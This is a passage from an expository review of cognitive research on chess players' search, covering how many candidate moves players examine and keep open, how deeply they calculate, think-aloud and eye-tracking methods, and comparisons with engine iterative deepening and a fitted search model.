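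After briefly looking over the position, the player calculated the bishop capture on d5 and decided that it won a piece for a pawn. Five minutes in, he looked for something better and examined five other ideas once each. He then went back to the capture, noticed that Black could recapture with a knight, and concluded that it won nothing. Next he considered moving a knight to e4 to help set up a checkmate, and saw that Black's queen could take a pawn and attack his bishop. The bishop would have to move, and the only sensible square for it was d5. After about 12 minutes he returned to the capture, checked Black's replies one by one, and played it.

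Newell and Simon asked which search procedure would produce this pattern. A depth-first program follows one line to the end, backs up one move, tries the alternatives there, and works back in this way to the position on the board. A breadth-first program looks at every position one ply away, then every position two plies away, and so on. The player instead followed a single line, often deeply, and then almost always started again from the position on the board.

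Progressive deepening needs little memory. The player has to imagine only one position at a time, and the board in front of him shows everything that has not changed. For each base move, he needs to remember only a summary of what he has found. If he loses track of a line, he can abandon it and start again without affecting the rest of his analysis.

The player sometimes considered more than one move at an imagined position. Newell and Simon therefore allowed their procedure to briefly consider several moves there but follow only one. This pattern fits 11 of the 15 places where his line branched. In 43 of the 53 cases where he had to think of a new move in an imagined position, he thought of just one.

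They also wrote six rules for what the player does from one episode to the next:

- He analyses each base move separately, building only on his earlier work on that move.
- He tries normal replies first and more unusual ones on later visits. For example, he first assumes that Black recaptures, and later asks whether Black could counterattack instead.
- He stays with a move after a good result and switches after a bad one.
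- He may give the opponent weak replies to see whether an idea could work at all.
- He interrupts his analysis to look at a promising move that he has just discovered.
- He checks for alternatives before making his final choice.

The rule about unusual replies explains how a player can repeat a line without wasting effort, because each time he tests something he assumed the time before. The rule about switching applied to 21 episodes. The player followed it in 16 and broke it in two, and another rule took priority in the other three. Only one clear example supports the last rule, and the player made no such check just before his final decision.

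The results support de Groot's claim that players return to the same moves better than they support his explanation of why. The player did go over the same moves repeatedly, searching deeper and considering new replies. But he gave up most of the alternatives after a single bad result, whereas in de Groot's order of priority the player first tries to repair the line. He may have been exploring, when one bad variation is enough to drop a move. Newell and Simon also found it hard to see an expectancy at work. They noticed one striking sign of it when he looked for alternatives to the capture and seemed to lower his standards, considering much poorer moves than elsewhere.

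The player is also a counterexample to the idea that weaker players seldom return to a move. He started 23 times from eight moves, so he returned 15 times, more than in any of de Groot's 46 protocols. Newell and Simon may have divided the transcript more finely than de Groot would have, which would raise the count, but the player clearly came back to the bishop capture several times.

Newell and Simon derived their rules from this one protocol and then checked them against it, so the good fit is partly to be expected. They did not build or run a program. Their procedure reproduces how the player moved between candidates, but it has no rule for choosing a new base move or for ending the analysis.

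### Iterative deepening in chess engines

Chess engines use a method with a similar name, iterative deepening. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, programmers introduced the term to distinguish their method from the more focused search that de Groot had described. The engine searches every base move to a depth of one ply, then starts again and searches to two plies, then three, and so on. Each new search begins with the best line from the one before.

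Repeating the shallower searches adds little work because most of the positions are at the greatest depth. If there are 35 legal moves in every position, a full search to four plies covers about 1.54 million positions. The searches to one, two and three plies add only about 45,000, or 3 per cent. David Slate and Larry Atkin developed an improved version of the method in the 1970s to control how long their program spent on a move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, early users were surprised that the series of searches often took less time than one search straight to the final depth.

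In its basic form, this method has an engine search all the base moves one ply deeper in each round. A person deepens only a few moves, and by very different amounts. Cortlever followed his rook move to b8 for nine plies, but never calculated most of his other legal moves. An engine also repeats its search on a fixed schedule, while a person returns to a move for a reason, such as a new idea or a disappointing alternative.

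Engines do have something like the maximal expectancy. In aspiration search, which Marsland describes, the program guesses the value of the position before it starts, for example to within a pawn either way. The guess lets it skip moves that cannot affect a result within that range. If the true value lies outside the range, the program has to search again with corrected limits. Landau also searched again when his first estimate proved too high, but he went back to one move he had already rejected and accepted it.

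## How many moves strong players examine

In the 46 protocols that de Groot analysed statistically, players examined an average of 4.5 different base moves. His three main positions offered 35 to 56 legal moves, and players examined about 9 to 15 per cent of them.

Two later researchers counted base moves in much the same way. Gobet gave position A to his 48 Swiss players. Campitelli (2003), in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, chose harder positions but tested only four players: a grandmaster rated 2550, an international master (the title just below grandmaster) rated 2500, an expert rated 2100 and a class B player rated 1750. They worked on three positions, which were de Groot's position C, an endgame problem from 1939, and a middlegame position from a 1984 game. Position C has no clear solution. The other two take a long calculation to solve, and Campitelli told the players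 that each had a single solution.

| Players | Position | Time limit | What counts as a candidate | Base moves examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot: 19 players of all levels | A (56 legal moves) | None | A move from which the player starts to calculate, in handwritten notes | 4.8 |
| De Groot: 5 grandmasters | A | None | Same | 4.2 |
| De Groot: 5 experts | A | None | Same | 3.4 |
| De Groot: 6 players | B, first part (35 legal moves) | None | Same | 3.3 |
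| De Groot: 5 players | B, second part (40 legal moves) | None | Same | 5.2 |
| De Groot: 5 players | C (37 legal moves) | None | Same | 5.6 |
| Gobet: 12 masters | A | 30 minutes | The first move of any line, on tape | 3.2 |
| Gobet: 12 experts | A | 30 minutes | Same | 4.8 |
| Gobet: 12 class A players | A | 30 minutes | Same | 6.5 |
| Gobet: 12 class B players | A | 30 minutes | Same | 4.8 |
| Campitelli: grandmaster | C; endgame; middlegame | 30 minutes each | Same | 13; 4; 4 |
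| Campitelli: international master | C; endgame; middlegame | 30 minutes each | Same | 9; 4; 1 |
| Campitelli: expert | C; endgame; middlegame | 30 minutes each | Same | 8; 2; 6 |
| Campitelli: class B player | C; endgame | 30 minutes each | Same | 9; 14 |

The figures from de Groot and Gobet are group averages, while Campitelli's are counts for individual players. He left out the class B player's middlegame session because of a technical problem.

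### What the count includes

Gobet prints the protocol of one Swiss expert, rated 2001, who spent 13 minutes on position A. The first move he thought of was a knight move to e4, but he put it off and never started a line with it, so it does not count as a base move. He did start lines from eight other moves, and each counts as one base move regardless of how long he spent on it. He dismissed the bishop move to h6 in six seconds, remarking that it "doesn't look good", and spent more than three minutes on a queen move to d2.

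The expert considered a reply by Black to only four of his eight moves. For the other four, he named the move, said what was good or bad about it and went on. If only moves whose consequences he worked out count as candidates, he had four. The averages in the table probably include other moves that players commented on without calculating, so they may overstate how many moves players calculated.

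The expert examined eight moves, but not the winning bishop capture on d5. The expert then played a pawn move that Gobet rated 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. Keres examined three moves in the same position, including the winning capture.

Some recent experiments ask players to list possible moves instead of thinking aloud. The players Raab and colleagues tested in 2026 listed two or three moves per position. These counts are not directly comparable with counts from think-aloud studies, because players can list a move without calculating anything and can calculate from a move they would not list.

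De Groot's 19 players together considered 22 different moves in position A, although each examined fewer than five on average. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) measures this kind of spread in a database of games, and reports that weaker players as a group follow a wider variety of paths than stronger ones. That could happen even if every player considered the same number of moves, because weaker players may agree less about which moves are good.

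### Grandmasters and experts

The five grandmasters examined 3, 4, 3, 5 and 6 moves in position A. Four of them played the winning capture and the other played the second-best move. They looked at several moves because they did not know at the start that one was clearly best. In 18 of the 19 protocols on position A, the last move the player examined was the one they played. Players therefore mostly tried other moves before settling on their choice, as Keres did.

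The five experts examined slightly fewer moves than the grandmasters, 3.4 on average, and chose much worse ones. Gobet rates the moves they played at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the grandmasters. De Groot concluded that the two groups differed little in how many moves they considered or how deeply they calculated. The grandmasters understood the position and decided on a move sooner.

Later writers have sometimes described this result too broadly. Gobet's own article introduces it as a comparison between top players and amateurs. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, write that the best players did not think further ahead than "less skilled practitioners", although they mention in the same paragraph that de Groot tested experts and grandmasters. A reader could easily take such phrases to mean that grandmasters think like beginners and differ only in how much they know.

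Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, put de Groot's experts about 600 Elo points above the average tournament player. A 400-point lead gives a player a 92 per cent chance of winning. Chassy and Gobet suggest that de Groot may have missed differences in search because he mostly compared very strong players with other strong players.

De Groot's groups were also too small to show a modest difference. With five players per group and the variation he found within groups, the averages would have had to differ by about two moves to reach statistical significance. The psychologist Dennis Holding raised the same objection about depth of search. De Groot's data therefore don't show whether grandmasters examine one move more or one move fewer than experts.

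### Weaker players

Gobet's larger sample does show a difference. The masters examined 3.2 moves on average and the class A players 6.5, which was the only statistically significant difference between any two groups. Seven of the 12 masters examined between one and three moves, while five of the 12 class A players examined between nine and 11.

The count does not fall steadily as skill rises. The weakest players, class B, examined an average of 4.8 moves, the same as the experts. They calculated fewer positions and looked less far ahead than any other group, so they may have examined fewer moves than the class A players because they searched less overall. The groups also overlapped a great deal. Among the masters, the standard deviation was 2.7 moves, nearly as large as their average, so a few masters must have examined many more moves than the rest.

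Masters may have considered fewer base moves than class A players partly because they stopped sooner. The masters thought for 11.3 minutes on average and the class A players for 18.5. All four groups took up new base moves at about the same rate, between 0.37 and 0.41 per minute. The masters may have found a satisfactory move sooner, which would keep their total low. If they were simply better at ignoring bad moves, one might expect them to take up new moves more slowly.

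The masters calculated 58 positions on average and the class A players 57, but the masters spread theirs over fewer base moves. That works out at about 18 positions per base move for the masters and nine for the class A players. The masters also tended to stay with a move rather than jump back and forth as the class A players did. They averaged 4.9 immediate reinvestigations, in which they started again from the move they had just examined, and 1.1 returns to a move they had left. The class A players averaged 2.4 immediate reinvestigations and 3.7 returns.

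This is the opposite of de Groot's claim that weaker players seldom return to a move after leaving it. Gobet's 12 class A players are better evidence than the one player de Groot mainly relied on, although all 12 worked on the same position.

Examining fewer moves is not always a sign of skill. Neil Charness compared younger and older players in 1981. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, the older players considered fewer base moves and searched just as deeply. They also mentioned the best move less often than the younger players did, which counted against Charness's first idea that they might be better at coming up with moves. They may have stopped looking once they had a move they liked.

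The number of base moves also does little to predict the quality of the final choice. Gobet looked for the combination of measures that best predicted how good his players' choices were. That combination included total time, average depth and the largest number of times a player investigated the same move in a row, but not the number of base moves. Together, the three measures explained only 35 per cent of the variation.

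### Different positions and longer thought

De Groot's averages for different positions range from 3.3 to 5.6 moves, and they do not rise with the number of legal moves. Position A has the most legal moves, 56, but players examined more moves in position C, which has 37. De Groot explained the low figure for the first part of position B by saying that few moves deserved attention and that players had to decide on a plan more than they had to calculate. In position C, they had to try out several moves and compare the results.

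The same player can also examine very different numbers of moves. The Dutch master Cortlever examined 11 in position A, the highest count in de Groot's material. He examined seven in the first part of position B, four in the second part and seven in position C. In another position, he took three minutes and examined only one. De Groot thought Cortlever tended to try out more moves than other masters, but he clearly didn't always do so.

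De Groot and Campitelli both used position C, so their players can be compared directly. De Groot gave it to two grandmasters, Euwe and Savielly Tartakower, who examined three moves each on average. The two masters examined seven each and a women's champion examined eight. Campitelli's four players examined between eight and 13, and his grandmaster examined the most.

Thinking time probably explains much of this gap. Euwe took 7 minutes and Tartakower took 15, while Campitelli's grandmaster used all 30 minutes. Campitelli suspects that de Groot's grandmasters either did not need more time or did not try as hard as they could. De Groot had to remind two of his five players to treat the position as they would in a tournament.

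Players with more time do not always consider more candidates, though. Campitelli's grandmaster also spent 30 minutes on the endgame and 30 on the middlegame, and examined only four moves in each. He calculated 313 positions in the endgame and 487 in the middlegame, counting repeats. De Groot's grandmasters averaged 35 positions in position A, with almost the same number of base moves. Handwritten notes may have left out some of their positions, but are unlikely to have left out nine out of ten. Campitelli's grandmaster put most of the extra work into the consequences of a few moves.

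The international master went furthest in this direction, examining a single base move for half an hour in the middlegame position. He calculated 456 positions, looked up to 28 plies ahead and found the best move. His line divided into 77 branches, so he was comparing many possibilities, but all of them came after that first move. A player can therefore carry out a very large search while considering only one base move.

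The international master worked roughly as Kotov recommended, naming his candidates and then examining them one at a time. In three sessions, he returned immediately to the same move 85 times, but only four times to a move he had left for another. But he ignored Kotov's rule against repeating an analysis. He averaged 405 positions per session, of which only 162 were different.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004) report that strong masters working on complex positions sometimes reached values ten times as high as in earlier studies on measures such as search depth and the number of positions examined. They conclude that earlier researchers greatly underestimated how much experts can search. Their tasks match those in Campitelli's thesis, so the data probably come from the same players and should not count as independent support. The number of candidate moves increased much less. It was about three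 times the earlier grandmaster average in position C and no higher than that average in the other two positions.

Gobet and Charness write that masters can narrow the choice to three or four plausible moves at each point in the tree. That agrees well with the masters and grandmasters in position A, but Campitelli's grandmaster examined 13 moves in a position where several seemed reasonable. These counts also cover only the position on the board. Newell and Simon's club player usually thought of just one move at each position he imagined, fewer than the three or four that Gobet and Charness give. Anyone who uses an average of four or five moves as the human figure should specify the position, the players and the time available.

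### Positions calculated and depth

Players of all levels calculate few positions by a computer's standards. De Groot's grandmasters averaged 35 positions in position A, and his experts averaged 31. In Gobet's sample, the masters, experts and class A players all averaged 57 or 58 and the class B players averaged 34, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Individuals ranged from 4 positions to 177.

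Average depth increased with skill. Gobet's class B players looked 2.9 plies ahead, his class A players 3.7, his experts 4.6 and his masters 5.0. Over the whole sample, depth rose by about 0.6 ply for every 200 Elo points. The longest line a player calculated did not depend reliably on skill. A class A player calculated the longest, at 23 plies, while no master went beyond 14. Gobet thinks the class A player calculated so far because he could not judge the positions until he reached a very simple endgame.

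Charness had found a similar increase in 1981, about half a ply for every 200 rating points. His players were rated from 1284 to 2004 and had ten minutes to think. To reconcile this with de Groot's result, Charness suggested that search depth increases up to about expert strength and then levels off. He later followed a Canadian player who improved from 1600 to 2300 over nine years, and found no significant increase in the player's search depth.

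Pertti Saariluoma's results from 1990 suggest that search depth may even decrease among the strongest players. He gave players tactical positions and up to ten minutes for each. Masters rated around 2200 searched the most, averaging 52 positions and a depth of 5.1 moves. A grandmaster and an international master averaged only 23 positions and a depth of 3.6 moves. They may have needed less search because they recognised the tactics sooner.

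Campitelli instead reports that search depth increases by 2.4 plies for every 200 rating points, with no sign of levelling off. This estimate is unreliable because the two strongest players looked furthest ahead in the middlegame position, for which the class B player has no result. The grandmaster averaged 19 plies there and the international master 16. In the two positions with results from all four players, the grandmaster averaged 6.7 plies, the international master 7.6, the expert 7.4 and the class B player 2.8. These figures fit Charness's suggestion better than they fit a steady increase.

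The evidence that stronger players calculate more positions is more convincing. In both those positions, the grandmaster and the international master calculated more than 300 positions, the expert fewer than 190 and the class B player about 90. All four had half an hour, so the two titled players also calculated much faster.

Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) found the same difference in speed with a larger sample in *Expertise in complex decision making*. Six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players thought aloud about two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the other players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results support de Groot's overall view. A player who searches faster has time to consider more candidates,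 but can also spend that time on the same few, as Campitelli's grandmaster did.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) cites a human search depth of four to six plies in a different board game, again increasing with expertise. The paper analyses the written reasoning of language models playing that game. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth made no significant difference after controlling for the number of first moves. In Gobet's experiment, by contrast, depth helped to predict the quality of a player's move and the number of base moves did not.

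### Holding's case for search

Holding believed that psychologists had given recognition too much credit and search too little. His SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge) attributes chess skill to searching further, evaluating positions better and knowing more about chess in general. Gobet and Simon replied that Chase and Simon had never left search out, because in their theory recognition suggests the moves that a player then searches.

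The two sides therefore disagree more about what makes experts' search good than about whether experts search. Holding also claimed that strong players search much deeper and wider than de Groot had suggested. Gobet and Simon accept that strong players search slightly deeper on average, but find no evidence that they search wider. The counts of base moves support Gobet and Simon on width. Gobet's masters examined fewer base moves than his class A players, and in Campitelli's endgame the class B player examined 14 while the grandmaster examined four.

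Gobet tested the predictions of the two accounts in his Swiss experiment. If strength comes mainly from search, strong players should calculate more positions and look further ahead. If it comes mainly from recognition, they should examine fewer base moves, return to the same move more often, jump between moves less and have a shorter first phase. The masters looked further ahead on average but did not calculate more positions than the experts or class A players. Their first phase lasted 1.1 minutes, compared with 4.2 for the class B players.

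The results for the number of base moves don't fully support the recognition account, although Gobet concludes that all its predictions were confirmed. Masters differed reliably only from class A players, and all four groups took up new moves at the same rate. Holding's theory was also too vague to give a definite prediction for the number of base moves, so the result does not count strongly against it.

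Another of Gobet's analyses gives recognition firmer support. A player's rating explained 29 per cent of the variation in the quality of the chosen move. Rating still explained 18 per cent after Gobet controlled for search depth and the number of positions searched, so strong players had an advantage that the amount of search did not explain. That advantage could come from recognising better moves or from judging positions better, neither of which Gobet measured directly.

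Campitelli showed his four players 49 tactical problems and gave them ten seconds to name the winning move in each, which left almost no time to search. The grandmaster solved 23, the international master 18, the expert four and the class B player two. Differences this large are hard to explain by calculation, although a fast player can look a few plies ahead in ten seconds.

Holding's best evidence was his experiment with Reynolds, in which stronger players chose better moves in random positions without remembering those positions any better. Gobet and Charness describe a later version in which Schultetus and Charness (1999) tested memory again after the players had looked for a move. This time the stronger players remembered the positions better. They had apparently found meaningful patterns while calculating, as Gobet and Simon had argued. But they could also have remembered more because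 they analysed the positions more thoroughly, so the result does not show that recognising patterns led them to the better moves.

Gobet reconciles the two accounts by arguing that patterns affect search in two opposite ways. They make search easier by suggesting moves, but less necessary by showing who stands better. He proposes that players first learn which moves go with a pattern and only later which side it favours, because a concrete move is easier to learn than an uncertain judgement. Players should then search more as they approach master level and less as they become stronger still, which would explain why Saariluoma's two strongest players searched less than his masters.

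Campitelli and Gobet add that strong players adapt to the task, searching extensively when a position is complex and they have time, and otherwise relying mostly on recognition. This explains why grandmasters calculated 35 positions in one experiment and hundreds in another. It also makes it harder to test whether search decreases at the highest skill levels, since a grandmaster who searches little may just have received an easy position.

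Gobet's computer model SEARCH does not predict such a decrease, since average depth in the model keeps rising with skill. But Gobet and Charness point out that the model's results vary widely in small samples, so a few strong players could search less than weaker ones by chance. Saariluoma's finding could therefore reflect a real decrease or chance, and a sample with one grandmaster and one international master is too small to show which.

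## How many candidates are open at one moment

The totals in the previous section build up slowly. Gobet's 48 players took up a new base move about once every two and a half minutes, so a player who examines five moves may have given up the first long before thinking of the fifth. The number of open candidates better reflects how many moves a player is choosing between at once. A base move is open from the first episode that starts from it until the last.

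### One protocol, episode by episode

Player S21 in Gobet's experiment is the Swiss expert who examined eight moves in position A without finding the winning capture. After looking over the position for two minutes, he went through 12 episodes in just under 11 minutes. In the table, N stands for knight, Q for queen and x for a capture, and Rfe1 means the rook on the f-file moves to e1.

| Episode | Seconds | Move examined | Open moves | Number open |
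|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | Bxf6 | Bxf6 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | Rfe1 | Rfe1 | 1 |
| 3 | 31 | Rfd1 | Rfd1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | Bh6 | Bh6 | 1 |
| 5 | 48 | Nxd5 | Nxd5 | 1 |
| 6 | 134 | b4 | Nxd5, b4 | 2 |
| 7 | 34 | Nc4 | Nxd5, b4, Nc4 | 3 |
| 8 | 13 | Nxd5 | Nxd5, b4 | 2 |
| 9 | 43 | None | b4 | 1 |
| 10 | 122 | Qd2 | b4, Qd2 | 2 |
| 11 | 70 | Qd2 | b4, Qd2 | 2 |
| 12 | 95 | b4 | b4 | 1 |

In episode 9, S21 only checked whether he had to worry about Black capturing a pawn. He did not examine a move of his own.

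Gobet did not count open moves, so the last two columns are a new calculation from his list of episodes. Each move counts as open from its first episode to its last, including both. That is four episodes for Nxd5, seven for b4, two for Qd2 and one for each of the other five moves, or 18 in total. Dividing by the 12 episodes gives an average of 1.5 open moves per episode.

S21 examined eight moves but never had more than three open, and he had three open only during the 34 seconds he spent on Nc4. Weighting each episode by its length raises the average slightly, to 1.6. If we count only the four moves to which he considered a reply as candidates, he never had more than two open.

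### Other players

The same calculation works for any protocol that lists the episodes in order. The class player (C2; A), who made ten starts in position A, had at most three moves open at once and 1.6 on average. Cortlever, who made 14 starts in the difficult position B, also had at most three open, but his average was 2.1.

Some players keep more moves open. In *Thinking Aloud Indicators in Chess Players' Complex Problem-Solving in a Three-Move Experiment*, Przewoźnik and Biela (2024) asked 16 strong Polish players (average rating 2229) to think aloud about a position where White needed a counterattack to survive. Before their first move, the players examined 5.25 different moves on average, about as many as in earlier studies. But they switched between moves so often that they must have returned to a move they had left about eight times, compared with an average of 1.9 times in de Groot's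 protocols.

Przewoźnik and Biela do not print the sequence for each player. They explain their measures with an example of 20 starts from six moves, in which at most five moves are open at once and the average is 2.7. They do not say whether the example comes from a real player. They also print part of a real protocol, in which the player started several times from one move, then from a second, then from a third, and never went back, so only one move was open at a time.

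Players in the older studies also often had only one candidate open at a time. A move can stay open while the player examines another only if the player later returns to it. In 17 of de Groot's 46 protocols, the player never returned to a move after leaving it, so no more than one move was open at once.

Gobet counted how many separate times each player took up each move, and recorded the player's highest count. The average was 1.4 for his 12 masters and 2.7 for his class A players. The minimum is one, so at least seven of the masters must have scored exactly one, meaning they never returned to a move after leaving it. In position A, at least, most masters considered their candidates one after another.

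### Moves kept in reserve

These figures may be too low, because a player can remember a move without calculating from it again. S21 liked the rook moves to e1 and d1 but calculated from each only once. By the definition above, each move counts as open for only one episode, although he had no reason to forget it.

We can instead count a move as open until the player judges it to be bad. This is easy to do from Gobet's diagram of the protocol, which marks each line as positive, negative or unclear. By this count, S21 had up to five moves open at once, and 3.4 on average. Including the knight move to e4 that he put off at the start would raise the maximum to six.

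He may well have remembered at least one of these moves. In his last episode, he planned to advance the b-pawn and then move the rook to e1, which he had first considered more than eight minutes earlier. But the board was in front of him the whole time, so he could also have found the move again without remembering it.

For the same reason, even an average of 1.5 could be too high. S21 left the pawn move to b4 for five episodes before coming back to it. He may have kept it in mind all that time, or forgotten it and thought of it again.

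A move can also stay open after its last episode because the player intends to play it. Cortlever spent his last two starts ruling out alternatives to the rook move he had already settled on. Counting that move as open until he played it raises his average number of open candidates from 2.1 to 2.2 and leaves the maximum at three.

### Limits on memory

Gobet estimates that short-term memory holds perhaps four chunks. If a candidate and the player's verdict on it take up one chunk, four candidates would fill short-term memory and leave no room for the position the player is imagining. This suggests a practical limit of two or three candidates, which agrees with the protocols of S21, C2 and Cortlever. The agreement is only rough because nobody has measured how much short-term memory a candidate takes up.

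Players can also use long-term memory. Storing a new chunk there takes about eight seconds, and S21 spent an average of 55 seconds on each episode. Only his glance at the bishop move to h6 took less than eight seconds, so he had time to store a verdict on every other move and recall it later. Short-term memory limits how many candidates a player can compare directly, but not how many the player can come back to.

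Calculation is slow as well. Gobet suggests a limit of perhaps eight positions a minute, and only two of his 48 players exceeded it. S21's rate was four a minute. At this pace, a player seems to work out one line at a time and leave the other open candidates for later.

### What players leave unsaid

All these figures depend on what players said aloud. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, answer the objection that talking changes how people think. They recommend asking people to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts without explaining them. A few warm-up exercises help, such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud.

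According to Ericsson and Simon, studies that followed this procedure found no change in the sequence of thoughts compared with people who worked in silence. Their 1993 review covered about 30 new studies. But when researchers asked people to explain their thinking, performance often changed, usually for the better. De Groot also wanted players to report their plans and other considerations, which may have encouraged some explaining.

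This evidence is a good reason to trust the order of the moves in a protocol. It is a weaker reason to think that no moves are missing, and Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that protocols are often a "relatively incomplete record" of what goes into solving a problem.

Przewoźnik and Biela trained their players to think aloud before the experiment. They avoided asking which possibilities a player was checking, because the question might suggest that the player should be checking some. Even after training, they say, players do not mention every move they consider. Przewoźnik and Biela trust the sequence of fresh starts more than the record of individual moves, because a player who silently calculates a whole line usually pauses noticeably, while one who rejects a move in a second or two does not.

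Missing a quick, unspoken rejection affects the total number of candidates more than the number open at one moment. If S21 had rejected the bishop move to h6 silently, his total would have fallen from eight to seven, but the maximum open at once would still be three and the average about 1.5.

An unreported return to an earlier move affects the count more. If S21 had glanced back at the rook move to e1 during episode 11 without mentioning it, that move would have been open for ten episodes instead of one. The maximum number of open candidates would then be four and the average 2.25. A protocol can therefore considerably understate how many candidates are open even if it includes every move the player considered.

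De Groot left out moves that players named only in the first phase, which has a similar effect. Players may have several moves in mind while they look over the position, but these don't count as open until the players start to calculate from them.

The end of the first phase is also hard to identify. Gobet mentions that de Groot saw no sharp line between listing possible moves and starting to search. During his first two minutes, S21 already considered exchanging his bishop for the knight on f6, and called the idea "ridiculous" because he would lose the bishop. His first episode then started with the same exchange. Gobet's figures for S21 are also inconsistent, since he counts eight base moves but calculates the rate per minute from nine.

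People can also name only one move at a time, so a player who weighed two moves at once would still report them one after the other. De Groot based his analysis on the psychologist Otto Selz's view of thinking as a linear series of operations, and Ericsson and Simon describe it as a sequence of thoughts. Think-aloud studies therefore cannot show whether players ever consider several moves in parallel.

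### Where players look

Eye tracking shows where players look without relying on what they choose to say. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 unrated club players. The players had up to three minutes to choose a move in each of 12 positions. In four of these, a move in one corner of the board looked like the start of a familiar checkmate, but the best move was elsewhere.

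In one of the four positions, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that corner until they decided. The other nine experts found the best move. They spent less and less of their time looking at the corner, but made more separate visits to it than the players who chose the familiar move. This difference grew over time.

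These nine experts may have been going back and forth between two candidates, in which case both were open. But Sheridan and Reingold recorded visits to a region, which don't show what move a player was considering. A player who looked at the corner again could have been checking the enemy king's defences or considering a different move there, and one who never looked away could have been comparing several moves within the corner.

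Eye movements can also reveal attention to moves that players might not mention when thinking aloud. Across all four positions, the experts first looked at the corner after an average of 407 milliseconds and the club players after 719. Sheridan and Reingold conclude that players began by considering the familiar move. In three of the positions, that move was a blunder and no expert chose it, so if Sheridan and Reingold are right, the experts considered it and rejected it.

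Players in the earlier eye-movement experiment by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet were mistaken when they said they were looking for alternatives. A general remark such as "I am looking for something else" is therefore weaker evidence of a second candidate than a move the player names.

Players may also consider moves on squares they never look at directly. De Winter, Koelmans and colleagues note in *A Role of Peripheral Vision in Chess* that earlier research suggests experts use peripheral vision to judge positions and find the best moves, but that researchers have mostly inferred this rather than tested it in controlled experiments. If experts do see moves this way, a record of where they look could miss some candidates.

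### How long players think

Online games provide far more data than any laboratory experiment, but they show only which move a player chose and how long it took. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12.5 million Lichess games to find out whether players think longer when thinking is more useful.

For each position, they used the chess engine Stockfish to find the move that looked best after a search to depth 1 and the move that was best after a search to depth 15. They defined the benefit of computation as

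B = U(best move at depth 15) − U(best move at depth 1),

where U is the chance of winning after the move, according to the deeper search. B is zero if both searches choose the same move. It is large if the move that looks best at first is much worse than the best one.

Players thought longer when B was higher. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer when B was 0.4 than when it was zero. The relationship was somewhat stronger among higher-rated players.

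A player cannot know B before thinking, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They took the five moves that Stockfish ranked highest at depth 1 and modelled the true value of each with a normal distribution centred on that first estimate. The expected benefit is high when these distributions overlap a lot, because further thought could then easily change which move looks best. Expected benefit predicted thinking times better than B did.

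Russek and colleagues limited the set to five moves to keep the calculation manageable. They did not measure how many moves players had in mind, so this result does not mean that players consider five. A player who compared only the two leading moves would also think longer when those two were hard to tell apart.

Thinking time might still increase with the number of candidates. In many simpler tasks, response times rise with the logarithm of the number of options, a pattern known as Hick's law. Russek and colleagues mention it as another possible reason why thinking time rose steeply at first and then more slowly as the benefit increased. But we cannot infer the number of candidates from thinking time alone, because a player who thinks for 30 seconds may have compared six moves briefly or examined one in depth.

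The pace of a think-aloud session is also a poor guide to ordinary online play. In ten-minute games, players averaged between 10 and 20 seconds per move. If they switched between candidates as slowly as Gobet's players, they would seldom reach a second one. Presumably they either examine a single move most of the time or switch much faster than people do when thinking aloud.

### A search model fitted to players' moves

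Another way to study breadth is to build a model that searches and adjust it until it makes the same choices as people. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues did this for a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The model chooses a move as follows:

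1. It scores the position after each legal move with a quick formula that counts features such as three pieces in a row.
2. It discards every move whose score is more than a certain threshold below the best.
3. It follows the line that currently looks best for both sides, adds all the legal moves at the end of it, and discards the weak ones in the same way.
4. It uses the new scores to update the values of the earlier moves. If a different base move now looks best, it continues from that one.
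5. After each round, it either stops, with a fixed probability, or returns to step 3.

The base moves that survive step 2 correspond to open candidates. The model extends only one line at a time but keeps a value for each of the others, so it can return to them if the current line turns out worse than expected. People do something similar when they go back to an earlier move, although the model never loses a value.

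Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of 40 people who played against one another. It correctly predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than random guessing would. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the actual times at 0.35 on average. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares the model searched correlated with where the players looked at 0.54 on average.

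These results support the idea that people search selectively and return to the most promising line. They are less informative about how many candidate moves people keep open at once. A player could use any empty square now or later, so someone who looks at five squares may be considering five candidates or one line of five moves.

In principle, the threshold in step 2 could be used to estimate breadth, because it determines how many moves the model keeps. Van Opheusden and colleagues instead report how deeply the model searched, which was usually four to six moves. This depth depends mainly on the probability of stopping (correlation −0.87) and only slightly on the threshold (−0.21), so it is of little use for estimating breadth.

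They also compared the model with 22 alternatives, including one that never discards moves and one that always keeps a fixed number of them. They concluded that a good model needs a scoring formula, a search and some way to overlook things, but they did not list discarding weak moves as essential. The players' choices therefore don't clearly show how many candidates they kept.

People may also consider few moves because they fail to notice others. To match human play, the model has to randomly ignore some features of the board, so it can miss a winning move or an opponent's threat. Van Opheusden and colleagues looked at example positions where a version without such oversights failed to predict the player's choice. In most of them, the player had not looked at the square that this version preferred, and so had probably failed to notice the move rather than considered and rejected it.

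## How many candidates an efficient search examines

Any searcher with a limited budget has to choose between considering more moves and looking further ahead. People may examine few moves partly because they think slowly and overlook things. Given this tradeoff, though, a searcher without those weaknesses would not necessarily examine many more.

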